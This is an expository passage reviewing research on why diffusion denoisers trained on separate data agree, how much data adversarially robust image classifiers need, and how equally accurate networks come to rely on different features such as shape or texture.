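The difference between a learned density and the true one has two parts. *Variance* is how much the learned density changes when a new sample replaces the training set. *Bias* is the error that remains because the network and its training favour the wrong kind of function. Kadkhodaie and colleagues measured variance by comparing two models, but they could not measure bias on photographs because the ideal denoiser for photographs is unknown. They took the high quality of the generated faces as evidence of low bias, but acknowledged that high quality does not guarantee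 it.

The researchers studied bias using artificial images for which theory provides the right answer. One set showed disks that varied in horizontal position, vertical position, size, brightness and background brightness, giving it five intrinsic dimensions. At low noise, an ideal denoiser leaves noise only along these five directions. A U-Net trained on 100,000 disks left noise along all five, but also in wave-like patterns along the disk's edge and across the background. The number of extra directions grew as the noise fell. This error appears to come from the network's built-in bias, so two U-Nets trained on separate sets of disks would probably share it.

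The same preference for waves that follow an image's contours also helps on other images. On artificial pictures with smooth regions and boundaries, for which such patterns should work well in theory, the networks' error fell at close to the best possible rate as the noise decreased. Photographs have many smooth regions and contours, so the networks' bias may suit them well, but this is less direct evidence than a comparison with a known density would be.

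Two models can also agree because their training sets have similar simple statistics. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) trained a convolutional network and a transformer on each of two separate sets of 30,000 faces, at 32 by 32 pixels. All four models produced similar faces from the same noise, so the agreement did not depend on a shared architecture. A linear formula that used only the mean and covariance of the training pixels predicted much of what the faces looked like. When Wang and colleagues split the data so that the two halves had different means or variances, the networks agreed much less.

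### A Gaussian with one distinctive direction

In *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, Maillard and Goldt (2026) used a simpler generator to work out exactly what agreement implies. Their data are Gaussian, with variance 1 in every direction except one, where it is 1 + β. This direction represents the dominant pattern in the data, such as a change in lighting, and β is its strength. The generator estimates the covariance matrix from n samples. To produce a new sample, it multiplies a list of D random numbers by the square root of the estimated matrix.

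Maillard and Goldt trained two such generators on separate samples and defined three overlaps, each an absolute cosine between 0 and 1. The memorisation overlap m compares a generated sample with the most similar training sample. The convergence overlap q compares the two generators' outputs from the same random numbers. The recovery overlap Q compares their estimates of the direction of largest variance.

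When D is very large, m is 1 for a single training sample and already down to about 0.3 for 100. Convergence takes much more data, with q rising gradually as n becomes comparable to D. Recovery depends on β as well. Q stays at zero until

n / D = 1 / β²,

and above this threshold, with γ = n/D, it is

Q = (β²γ − 1) / (β(1 + βγ)).

The threshold exists because a finite sample makes some directions appear to have more variance than others by chance. Even if the true variance is 1 in every direction, the largest sample variance is about (1 + √(D/n))², where D is the number of input dimensions and n is the number of training images. For ImageNet, which has 8.5 training images per input dimension, that is 1.80. A direction with a true variance of 1.3 would be hard to pick out from the many directions with larger sample variances.

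At D = 150,528, recovering a direction with β = 0.5 takes more than 4D samples, or about 602,000, and recovering one with β = 0.1 takes more than 100D, or about 15 million. A sample the size of ImageNet is enough to recover only directions with β above about 0.34. Recovery only begins at these thresholds. At β = 0.5, Q reaches 0.9 only at 58 samples per dimension, or about 8.7 million samples.

Yet q is already about 0.97 with a sample the size of ImageNet, so two generators could give almost the same output from the same random numbers even if their estimates of a dominant direction with β = 0.3 were unrelated. With β = 2, recovery of the direction comes first, beginning at about 37,600 samples, when q is only about 0.23.

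This happens because q averages over all 150,528 directions, so any one of them hardly affects it. Maillard and Goldt prove that q sets upper and lower bounds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence per dimension between the true and learned distributions. Q instead governs how quickly another distance, the largest mismatch along any single direction, approaches zero. They also point out that when the data are not Gaussian, two generators could miss the same kinds of image, so their outputs would match but both would be far from the true distribution.

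These thresholds come from a linear model of Gaussian data and do not estimate how many photographs a neural network needs. In real images, coarse patterns have far more variance than fine ones, so even small samples give similar estimates of the direction with the largest variance. Q therefore rises quickly even if the generators have learned no further structure.

Maillard and Goldt therefore adapted the measure for real images. They split each image into waves of different frequencies, rescaled every wave to have the same variance across the dataset, and compared the strongest pattern of correlation among the waves. On CelebA faces and patches from ImageNet, this adjusted overlap rose sharply as the sample grew. They also randomised the positions of the waves in each face, which destroys the correlations but keeps the variances. The adjusted overlap then stayed near zero, while q and Q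 hardly changed.

Maillard and Goldt also trained convolutional denoisers on separate sets of CelebA faces, then applied the adjusted measure to the generated images and to images that Kadkhodaie and colleagues had generated. Both sets of images showed a sharp transition in the adjusted overlap, so the distinction between convergence and recovery is not limited to the linear generator. For the faces, they plotted the transition against the number of images divided by the image width, not by the number of pixels. The strongest correlations in faces thus seem to need far fewer examples than a weak direction in the Gaussian calculation.

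### Where the two models disagree

The original comparison started from pure noise. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, repeated it with separate sets of 100,000 faces and again got similar outputs. They then gave both models photographs with a little added noise and compared the directions in which the models changed each image. The directions were nearly the same at a noise level of σ = 1, but their cosine similarity was only 0.55 at σ = 0.001.

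For models trained on 10,000 images or more, the lowest cosine similarity levelled off at 0.55 to 0.60. Two random directions in 6,400 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01, so these models still had much in common. If each direction is the sum of a shared part and an unrelated part, with the same proportions in both models, a cosine of 0.55 means that the unrelated part makes up 45% of the squared length. Models trained on 1,000 images or fewer had similarities close to zero at low noise.

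The models also removed faint noise poorly. At σ = 0.05, denoising barely moved an image closer to the clean original, and at lower noise levels it moved the image further away. This rules out the possibility that the models had simply learned different but equally good corrections.

The models' outputs looked alike at every noise level, so this result doesn't mean that they generate visibly different skin or hair. A σ of 0.001 is only about a quarter of the gap between adjacent brightness levels in an 8-bit image. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also stopped generation at σ = 0.05, so their matching faces did not depend on the denoisers' behaviour below that level. The result does mean that matching faces are not evidence of matching densities at the finest scale. Models that assign high probability to the same faces can still differ in which tiny changes raise a face's probability.

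Too little data is one possible cause of the differences between the two models. Wang and colleagues' theory of linear denoisers predicts that two models disagree most along directions whose variance is close to the noise variance, after a correction for sample size. At low noise, these directions correspond to fine detail. Linear denoisers trained on separate sets of faces differed as predicted, in the broad shape of the face at high noise and in fine highlights at low noise. The theory also predicts that denoisers trained on few images suppress low-variance detail too strongly, so this detail takes more images to learn.

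The training objective may be another cause. A denoiser that returned its input unchanged would have a squared error of σ² per pixel, which is one millionth at σ = 0.001. Improving on this hardly changes a training loss that also includes noise levels up to σ = 1. Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute a loss of accuracy in one of their own tests to this weak emphasis on low noise. In Pavlova and Wei's experiments, models with an objective that targets the score directly also diverged at low noise, but less sharply. Both this result and the lack of much improvement between 10,000 and 100,000 images support the explanation, but neither rules out a shortage of data.

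Errors of this kind also occur in low dimensions. Pavlova and Wei trained models on 100,000 points from a spiral-shaped distribution in two dimensions, where they could calculate the true score. All the models moved points straight towards the centre of the distribution instead of following its curve. With so many points in two dimensions, the curse of dimensionality is unlikely to explain the errors, which probably come from the networks and their training.

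### From image generators to classifiers

None of these experiments trained a classifier, so conclusions about classifiers are inferences. The best supported is that a large input dimension and a finite training set are not enough to make networks learn different functions, because two denoisers with no training images in common learned nearly the same function at high noise. If classifiers with similar accuracy differ more than these denoisers did, part of the explanation must lie in their task, architecture or training.

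A likely reason is that a denoiser has to predict all 6,400 pixels of each face from a noisy version, whereas a classifier has to predict only a label. The noise also gives the denoiser's inputs some component along every direction, including directions orthogonal to all the training photographs, and the loss penalises the network for leaving that noise in place. Ordinary classifier training has no comparable requirement. The same number of photographs therefore probably constrains a classifier less than a denoiser, particularly for inputs unlike any photograph.

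The thresholds for recovering a dominant direction apply less well to classifiers. Maillard and Goldt's generator has to find the direction from the variance of the images alone, but a classifier also has labels, which provide more evidence of a low-variance direction if they depend strongly on it. A classifier might therefore learn a direction that a generator misses at the same sample size. It might also ignore a direction that dominates the images but is unrelated to the label.

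The disagreement at low noise may matter more for adversarial examples. These attacks are commonly limited to changing each pixel by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. That is below the noise level at which Pavlova and Wei's denoisers stopped being useful, and Pavlova and Wei conclude that diffusion models may struggle to clean adversarial images before a classifier labels them. A comparison of denoisers cannot show whether classifiers trained on separate data also disagree most about changes of this size.

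## How many images a robust classifier needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) asked in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* whether a training set large enough for high ordinary accuracy is also large enough for high robust accuracy.

After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a convolutional network classified nearly all the training images correctly even under attack. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack and 47% under attack. The network could therefore represent a function that was robust around the training images, but much of this robustness did not carry over to new ones. On MNIST, accuracy under attack was around 90%, with little difference between training and test images.

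### One training image can be enough

To study the effect exactly, Schmidt and colleagues used artificial images from two classes. A hidden pattern θ, a list of D numbers with length √D, distinguishes the classes. An image with label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, is

x = yθ + σh,

where h is a list of independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1 and σ sets the amount of noise.

Suppose D = 150,528, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 10. The noise in each value is ten times as large as the pattern, so a single value points to the correct class only 54% of the time. A simple learner multiplies each of its n training images by its label and averages them. This gives the weights

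w = θ + (σ/√n) g,

where g is another list of independent Gaussian numbers. The classifier labels a new image by the sign of w·x. With one training image, each weight is the correct value, +1 or −1, plus an error of typical size 10.

For a new image with label +1, the score is w·x = w·θ + σ(w·h). The first term is close to θ·θ = D = 150,528, because the errors in w mostly cancel when multiplied by θ. The second term is random, with a standard deviation of σ times the length of w, or about 39,000. The average score is 3.9 standard deviations above zero, so the classifier mislabels about one image in 18,000.

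With one training image and σ well above 1, the score has an average of D and a standard deviation of about σ²√D. One image is therefore enough if σ is small compared with D^(1/4), which is 19.7 here. Schmidt and colleagues prove that one image gives an error of at most 1%, with high probability, if σ is below a constant times D^(1/4).

### How small errors add up

The gradient-sign attack lowers this classifier's score by ε times the sum of the weights' magnitudes. With one training image, the weights' average magnitude is about 8. There are 150,528 weights, so at ε = 0.5 the attack lowers the score by 0.5 × 8 × 150,528, or about 600,000. That is four times the average score, so the classifier gets practically every attacked image wrong.

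A robust classifier exists for these data. With perfect weights, w = θ, the same attack would lower the score by only half its average value. The learned classifier is vulnerable because its 150,528 weights all contain errors, whose effects mostly cancel on ordinary images but add up under attack.

More training images make the errors smaller. When errors dominate the weights, the average magnitude of a weight is about 0.8σ/√n, so the attack lowers the score by about 0.8εσD/√n. Keeping this below the average score D requires

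n > 0.64 ε²σ².

One training image gives good ordinary accuracy up to a noise level at which σ² is proportional to √D. At that level, the number of images needed for robustness is proportional to ε²√D. In the example with σ = 10 and ε = 0.5, a full calculation gives a robust error of about 50% with 19 training images and 1% with 27.

The square root of D is about 388 for an image of 150,528 values and 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. The number of images needed grows with √D but, as the example shows, is not equal to it. Schmidt and colleagues proved that 64ε²√D images are enough for this learner when ε is at most 1/4, though their result requires lower noise. At ε = 1/4 and D = 150,528, that is about 1,550 images, and fewer may be enough.

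### Why a better algorithm cannot avoid the problem

No other method would need far fewer images than averaging. Schmidt and colleagues prove that every learning algorithm, including those that train neural networks, needs at least a constant times ε²√D / log D images in this model. For the proof, they draw the entries of θ independently from a Gaussian with variance 1.

The best estimate of θ after training is the average of the labelled images multiplied by n/(σ² + n). With one image and σ = 10, its entries have a typical size of 0.1, and the largest of the 150,528 is usually below 0.5. When it is, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can subtract the entire estimate from images of one class and add it to images of the other. Given the training image, both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The expected robust error is at least 46% for every algorithm,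 even though simple averaging is almost perfect on ordinary images.

In this example, the proof shows that one image is too few but does not rule out that two are enough, while averaging needs about 27. The theorem is therefore more useful for understanding how the required number of images grows with dimension than for estimating the exact number.

The attacker's perturbation depends only on the training images, so it works against every classifier trained on them, whatever the architecture. But if two learners each train on a different single image, their weights have a cosine similarity of only about 0.01, yet each classifier makes one error in 18,000 ordinary images. An attack on one classifier at ε = 0.5 lowers the other's average score by only 4%. In this model, a shortage of data leads equally accurate classifiers to use very different weights, and the high dimension allows both to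 be accurate.

### A nonlinear classifier that closes the gap

The result depends on the type of data. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, every value is +1 or −1, as in a black-and-white picture, and matches the corresponding value in its class's pattern with probability 1/2 + τ. With D = 150,528 and τ = 0.05, one training image is again enough for almost perfect ordinary accuracy.

A linear classifier again needs a number of images that grows roughly as √D to resist changes comparable in size to τ. If the changes exceed 3τ, or 0.15 here, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, however many images it trains on. But a nonlinear classifier can first round each value to +1 or −1, which undoes any change smaller than 1, and then one training image is enough for robustness as well.

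MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so Schmidt and colleagues replaced a network's first layer with a fixed thresholding layer. The network then needed far fewer images to become robust. The original network could have learned the same thresholds, so the improvement came from a more suitable inductive bias. Thresholding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixel values are not nearly binary.

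The team also trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house-number digits. The attacks used *projected gradient descent*, which repeats the gradient-sign step and keeps the total change within ε. For each subset size, the team reported the best result over several training settings. On all three datasets, networks needed many more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it on unaltered images. On SVHN, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

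These experiments support the prediction that robustness needs more data, but they do not test whether the amount needed grows with √D. Schmidt and colleagues note that real images may have less noise than those in their model, or that an algorithm may have useful prior knowledge of the pattern. The noise in their model also varies equally in all D directions, whereas photographs vary in far fewer.

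### Extra images without labels

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) showed that the additional images do not need labels. In the Gaussian example, one labelled image produces a classifier that is almost always right. That classifier can label the other 26 images, and averaging all 27 gives robust weights. Carmon and colleagues prove that this procedure, called *self-training*, needs only a constant factor more images in the Gaussian model than training with true labels.

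On SVHN, adding 531,000 unlabelled images to 73,000 labelled ones raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. Using the true labels for the extra images added at most one more point, so most of the benefit came from seeing more images.

For CIFAR-10, the team selected 500,000 unlabelled pictures from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 was drawn from. Training on them raised robust accuracy to 62.5%, from 55.4% for a similar method without them. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

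The extra images helped only when combined with adversarial training. Ordinary self-training on the same images gave 96.4% ordinary accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Ordinary training does not penalize a network for using features that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse.

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, reached a different conclusion about ordinary training. They enlarged three datasets with generated images and found that robustness first fell as the data grew, then rose to a high level. But the networks also became so confident that the gradients of the loss with respect to the input almost vanished. Attacks that follow these gradients can then fail even when adversarial examples exist. Sun and colleagues regard the robustness as real, but the 0% that Carmon and colleagues measured makes this doubtful for CIFAR-10.

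### Millions of generated images

A diffusion model can supply far more training images than any photograph collection. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used up to 50 million generated images for CIFAR-10. The paper's best network has 70.69% robust accuracy on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. On the same test, Carmon and colleagues' network scores 59.53% and a network with ordinary training scores 0.0%.

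The quality of the generated images seems to matter as well as their number. On the leaderboard, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with 20 million images from the 2023 work reaches 67.31%. A 2021 entry with the same architecture used 100 million generated images but reaches only 63.38%, although the training methods may also have differed.

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench was still a network from 2024, with 73.71% robust and 93.68% ordinary accuracy. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained it on 300 million different generated images as well as CIFAR-10 photographs. CIFAR-100 images are the same size but fall into 100 classes instead of 10. The best entry for CIFAR-100 had only 42.66% robust and 75.22% ordinary accuracy, so input dimension alone does not determine how robust a classifier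 can be.

The success of training on generated images also complicates the explanation based on lack of data. A generator trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs adds no evidence about the world beyond those photographs. The lower bound for the Gaussian model applies to every algorithm, including one that first fits a generator and then trains on its images. The gains on CIFAR-10 therefore suggest that earlier classifiers had not used all the useful information in the original photographs. A diffusion model has its own inductive bias and is trained on a harder task, and a classifier can learn some of what the diffusion model learned by training on its images.

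### How slowly robust accuracy rises

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much more data and larger networks help. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. For images as good as real ones, their fitted formula for the test loss is

L = 6.69 / P^0.24 + 9.89 / n^0.23 + 0.48,

where P is the number of weights and n is the number of training images. The constant 0.48 is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. A separate fit converts the loss into robust accuracy, which is about 1.26 − 0.75L.

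For a network with 316 million weights, the two fits together give these predictions:

| Training images | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 67% |
| 100 million | 74% |
| 1 billion | 79% |
| 10 billion | 81% |
| Unlimited | 85% |

Halving the part of the loss that depends on the amount of data takes about 20 times as many images. In the Gaussian example, by contrast, going from 19 to 27 images cut the robust error from 50% to 1%. The Gaussian model explains why robust accuracy can require more data than ordinary accuracy, but it does not describe how robust accuracy improves on photographs.

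Larger networks also improve robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared models of very different sizes and found that the success rate of attacks fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights. This figure is an average over random perturbations, masks and corrupted images, so it is weak evidence about the worst-case changes that adversarial training targets.

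Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts a ceiling of about 90% when both the network and the data are unlimited. An alternative formula that they fitted to the same kind of experiment implies a ceiling of about 87%. Both figures assume that generated images are as good as real ones. For one of the generators they used, the main formula gives only about 84%.

### When people also get the label wrong

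To find out why a ceiling might exist, three members of Bartoldson's team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the team's best network. On average, they labelled about 64% of these correctly, and a much higher share of the unaltered versions. If they had also labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

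After the attacks, some of the small pictures no longer clearly showed the labelled object. The team judged 727 pictures invalid for this reason, using answers from the three people and from GPT-4, a model that can interpret images. For 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

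The comparison is approximate because it relies on three people from the research team and the attacks targeted the network. An attacker who could design perturbations against people might lower human accuracy further. Still, part of the shortfall from 100% comes from invalid pictures in the test, and more training data cannot remove it. Other theorems give limits on robustness that follow from the geometry of high-dimensional space and hold even with unlimited data.

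Matching estimated human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Training their best network took a little over 10^21 operations.

The fitted formula roughly estimates how much of the gap comes from limited data. For a network with 316 million weights trained on 100 million high-quality images, it predicts robust accuracy about 26 percentage points short of 100%. Limited data accounts for about 11 of those points, limited network size for about 5, and the remaining 10 would persist at any scale. The split applies to one family of networks and one training method on 32-by-32-pixel images, and better training choices could change it. Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous record by about one percentage point with the same amount of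 computation, by training a network less than a third as large on more images.

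## Networks with equal accuracy that rely on different features

In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, learners trained on different images could be equally accurate with almost unrelated weights. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues tested whether full-size image classifiers can differ even when trained on the same images (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet and changed only the random seed. The seed determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training, such as the order of the images.

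### Fifty networks with different seeds

D'Amour and colleagues then tested the copies on two kinds of unusual image. ImageNet-C adds artificial damage, such as pixelation or simulated snow, to the ordinary test photographs. ObjectNet has new photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. They also tested 30 copies of Big Transfer, a larger network. All 30 started from the same weights, which came from training on a bigger collection of images, and differed only in their final training on ImageNet.

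The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. The damage is at its most severe level.

| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | Big Transfer (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
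| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Accuracy varied more than 20 times as much between the 50 ResNet-50 copies on pixelated images as on ordinary photographs. If the scores on pixelated images follow a bell curve, the best and worst copies would be about 11 percentage points apart. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs gave little indication of how well it would do on damaged images. On ObjectNet, the spread was only about twice the spread on ordinary photographs.

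On average, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 16.0% of ordinary photographs and 50.9% of ObjectNet images. They agreed on the other 49.1% but could both be right on at most 25.9%, so they gave the same wrong label to at least 23% of all ObjectNet images.

Some of the spread in test scores is luck, because the test set is a finite sample. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) separated this luck from real differences between networks. Across 60,000 training runs of a small network on CIFAR-10, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The networks' mistakes on different images were almost independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks labelled one image correctly, 60.7% another, and 21.8% both, close to the 22.0% expected if the mistakes were independent. After Jordan subtracted the variation that independent mistakes would produce,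 the standard deviation of the networks' true accuracy was about 0.03 points.

Jordan did the same with 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet. The corrected standard deviation of accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. The networks' true accuracies on photographs therefore differed even less than their raw scores, and their differences on drawings were small but real.

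Networks with similar accuracy on ordinary images do not always differ this way on unusual ones. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that ordinary accuracy still broadly predicts accuracy on ObjectNet, and that the relationship is clearly linear for some kinds of damaged images. This is compatible with the seed experiment, since a spread of 0.2 points hardly shows on a line that covers networks of very different quality. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark built from real applications, found an average standard deviation of 2.6 points on shifted data and 2.0 on ordinary data, excluding two datasets where shifted accuracy was measured on small subgroups. Its training data came from several sources, and it provided shifted data for choosing between models. Both may have narrowed the range of classifiers that training could return.

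### How one procedure can return many classifiers

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many classifiers that do equally well on new images from the training distribution. This is stricter than the underdetermination in the linear example, where the classifiers only had to match on the training images. Neither the training loss nor an ordinary test can reliably distinguish these classifiers, so the starting weights can again decide which one training returns.

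Equally accurate classifiers can rely on different features even when only two features are available. Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs, and an animal's shape and texture each indicate the correct label 95% of the time. In the training distribution, both are right for 94% of images and both are wrong for 4%. Only the shape is right for 1%, and only the texture is right for another 1%. A classifier that uses only shape and one that uses only texture are both 95% accurate, but they disagree on 2% of images. Using both features cannot raise the accuracy, because each is right half the time when they conflict.

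Now suppose somebody breaks the correlation by giving each animal a random texture, while shape remains 95% predictive. The shape classifier is still 95% accurate, but the texture classifier falls to 50%, and the two disagree on half of the images. Nobody could have predicted this difference from their ordinary test scores alone.

The training loss slightly favours using both features. A classifier that uses both can be less confident when they conflict, which lowers the best achievable average loss from 0.286 to 0.261 bits per image. This advantage would disappear if the two features always agreed in training.

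D'Amour and colleagues give another example, with only two unknown numbers. In a standard model of an epidemic, each infected person infects others at a rate b and stays infectious for T days on average. Early on, the number of cases grows at the rate b − 1/T, so we can estimate only this difference from early case counts. Both b = 0.5 with T = 4 and b = 0.35 with T = 10 give a growth rate of 0.25 per day. But about 15% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and about 36% with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of T.

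D'Amour and colleagues argue that underspecification produces faults that vary between copies of a network. Other faults come from patterns in the training data. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions that they suspect are cancerous, and one classifier learned to rely on the marks. Because the marks help to predict the label in such data, training would favor their use in every copy of the network.

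Their theoretical analysis extends this to deliberately chosen changes. It uses networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. Two such networks with independent random weights have the same error on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can find a small shift that, when added to every input, triples one network's error and barely affects the other's. Ordinary networks also train their first layer, so they may share more weaknesses.

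### Which of two redundant features a network learns

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested which feature a network learns when either of two is enough to classify the images. They generated 224 by 224 pixel images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. In some training sets, two of these features matched perfectly, so every triangle might be red. They trained ResNet-50 and AlexNet, then measured how accurately linear classifiers could predict each feature from the networks' activations.

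When shape and colour were redundant, colour could be recovered almost perfectly from AlexNet's activations, but shape much less accurately. In some layers, shape was harder to recover than before training. When shape and texture were redundant, shape was easier to recover than texture. ResNet-50 gave the same order, with colour easiest to recover, then shape, then texture. Untrained networks also gave this order, so it reflects an inductive bias that exists before training.

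A feature can be recovered from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it to choose a label. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen measured use directly by making one feature uninformative and recording the network's accuracy. Each input was a list of 32 binary values. Half of the list contained an easy feature that a linear classifier could compute, and the other half contained a hard one that required an exclusive-or, in which no single value gives any information about the answer. The networks relied more on the easy feature even when it predicted the label only 80% of the time and the hard one predicted it 90% of the time, so they lost accuracy by favoring the feature that was easier to learn.

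*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) defines a feature's *availability* as how easily a network can extract it from the input. Its theory predicts that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, can favour a more available feature over a more predictive one, but that a linear network has no such bias.

A shared inductive bias can lead networks to rely on the same feature even when another predicts the label equally well. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 dataset in which Shah and colleagues joined handwritten digits to CIFAR photographs. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. Every network they trained relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph made no difference. Larger networks, adversarial training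 and combining several networks gave the same result.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain how the choice can depend on the amount of data. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The total length, apart from a part that is the same for every classifier, is

L + n × k,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the classifier, n is the number of training images, and k is the number of bits per label wasted by imperfect predictions. Suppose a texture rule has L = 1,000 and k = 0.3, while a shape rule has L = 10,000 and k = 0.1. The texture rule gives the shorter description until n reaches 9,000 / 0.2 = 45,000. If two rules predict equally well, k is the same for both, and the simpler one wins at any n.

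More data can also lead a network to rely on an unreliable feature if that feature is complex but predictive. Marty and colleagues built a dataset of handwritten digits with misleading colours and small watermarks that identified each image's source. They report that networks switched between features as the theory predicted. A network with enough data to learn the watermarks can do better on the training distribution but worse on images from a new source.

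### Shape against texture

Real photographs usually contain both shape and texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated them with *style transfer*, which redraws one picture with the textures of another. They made 1,280 *cue-conflict* images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and asked people and convolutional neural networks (CNNs) to choose among 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

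To find out whether the architecture caused this, Geirhos and colleagues redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time, so the architecture can learn to use shape. Training on ordinary ImageNet photographs does little to make it do so, because small patches are often enough to identify the object. A network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct label among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ordinary photographs. When it was trained and tested on the redrawn ones, that fell to 10.0%.

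Later work found problems with the cue-conflict images. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the texture covers the background as well as the object, which gives a network more evidence for the texture class. People also answered by clicking icons that showed each category's outline, which may have encouraged them to choose the shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on redrawn pictures did.

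The score also depends on which answers count. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of ImageNet-trained convolutional networks on the same images. When the networks could choose any ImageNet label, they named the shape class for 4% of images and the texture class for 21%. When they could choose only from the benchmark's own categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. Among answers that matched either class, the share that followed shape thus rose from about 16% to 40% in the same networks. On a new set of images that showed shape and texture separately, the networks identified 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. The two halves of that set contain different classes, so this is weak evidence of a general preference for texture.

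Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting two against each other. They smoothed away texture with a filter that mostly preserves edges. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into tiles and shuffled them. They used a 3-by-3 grid to disrupt the overall shape and a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered images. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images and the share of it that remained after each change.

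| | Unaltered accuracy | Texture smoothed | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 95% | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 93% | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 93% | 90% | 93% | 42% |
| ViT | 93% | 92% | 93% | 64% |
| DeiT | 93% | 93% | 94% | 73% |
| Swin | 95% | 91% | 92% | 71% |
| CLIP ViT | 94% | 95% | 96% | 76% |

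The last four are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how to combine information between them. CLIP, a vision-language model trained on images paired with text, had the results closest to people's. The original ViT performed similarly to a ResNet-50 with modern training, so switching to a transformer does not by itself make a network much less dependent on local shape.

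EfficientNetV2 and DeiT were equally accurate on unaltered images, but after the finer shuffle EfficientNetV2 kept 42% of its accuracy and DeiT kept 73%. The two versions of ResNet-50 differed by 34 percentage points even though they had the same architecture. These gaps are much larger than those D'Amour and colleagues found between random seeds, although the tests are different.

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture, but their tests did not suppress the two features equally. By their measurements, a smoothing filter like the one they used left about 52% of the texture, while the finer shuffle of image tiles left only about 18% of the shape. Accuracy may have fallen less after smoothing partly because smoothing changed the images less. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between tiles, and some modern training methods hide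 parts of the training images, which may prepare a network for such changes.

The two experiments also measure different things, namely which cue a network prefers when the cues conflict and how much its accuracy depends on texture. A network that can recognise an animal from either cue could choose the texture in every cue-conflict image, yet lose little accuracy when the texture is removed.

### Input dimension or correlated cues?

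None of these experiments varied only the input dimension. But the ambiguity does not require a large input, since the epidemic model had only two unknown numbers, and Hermann and Lampinen's networks, with 32 input values, relied on the easier feature.

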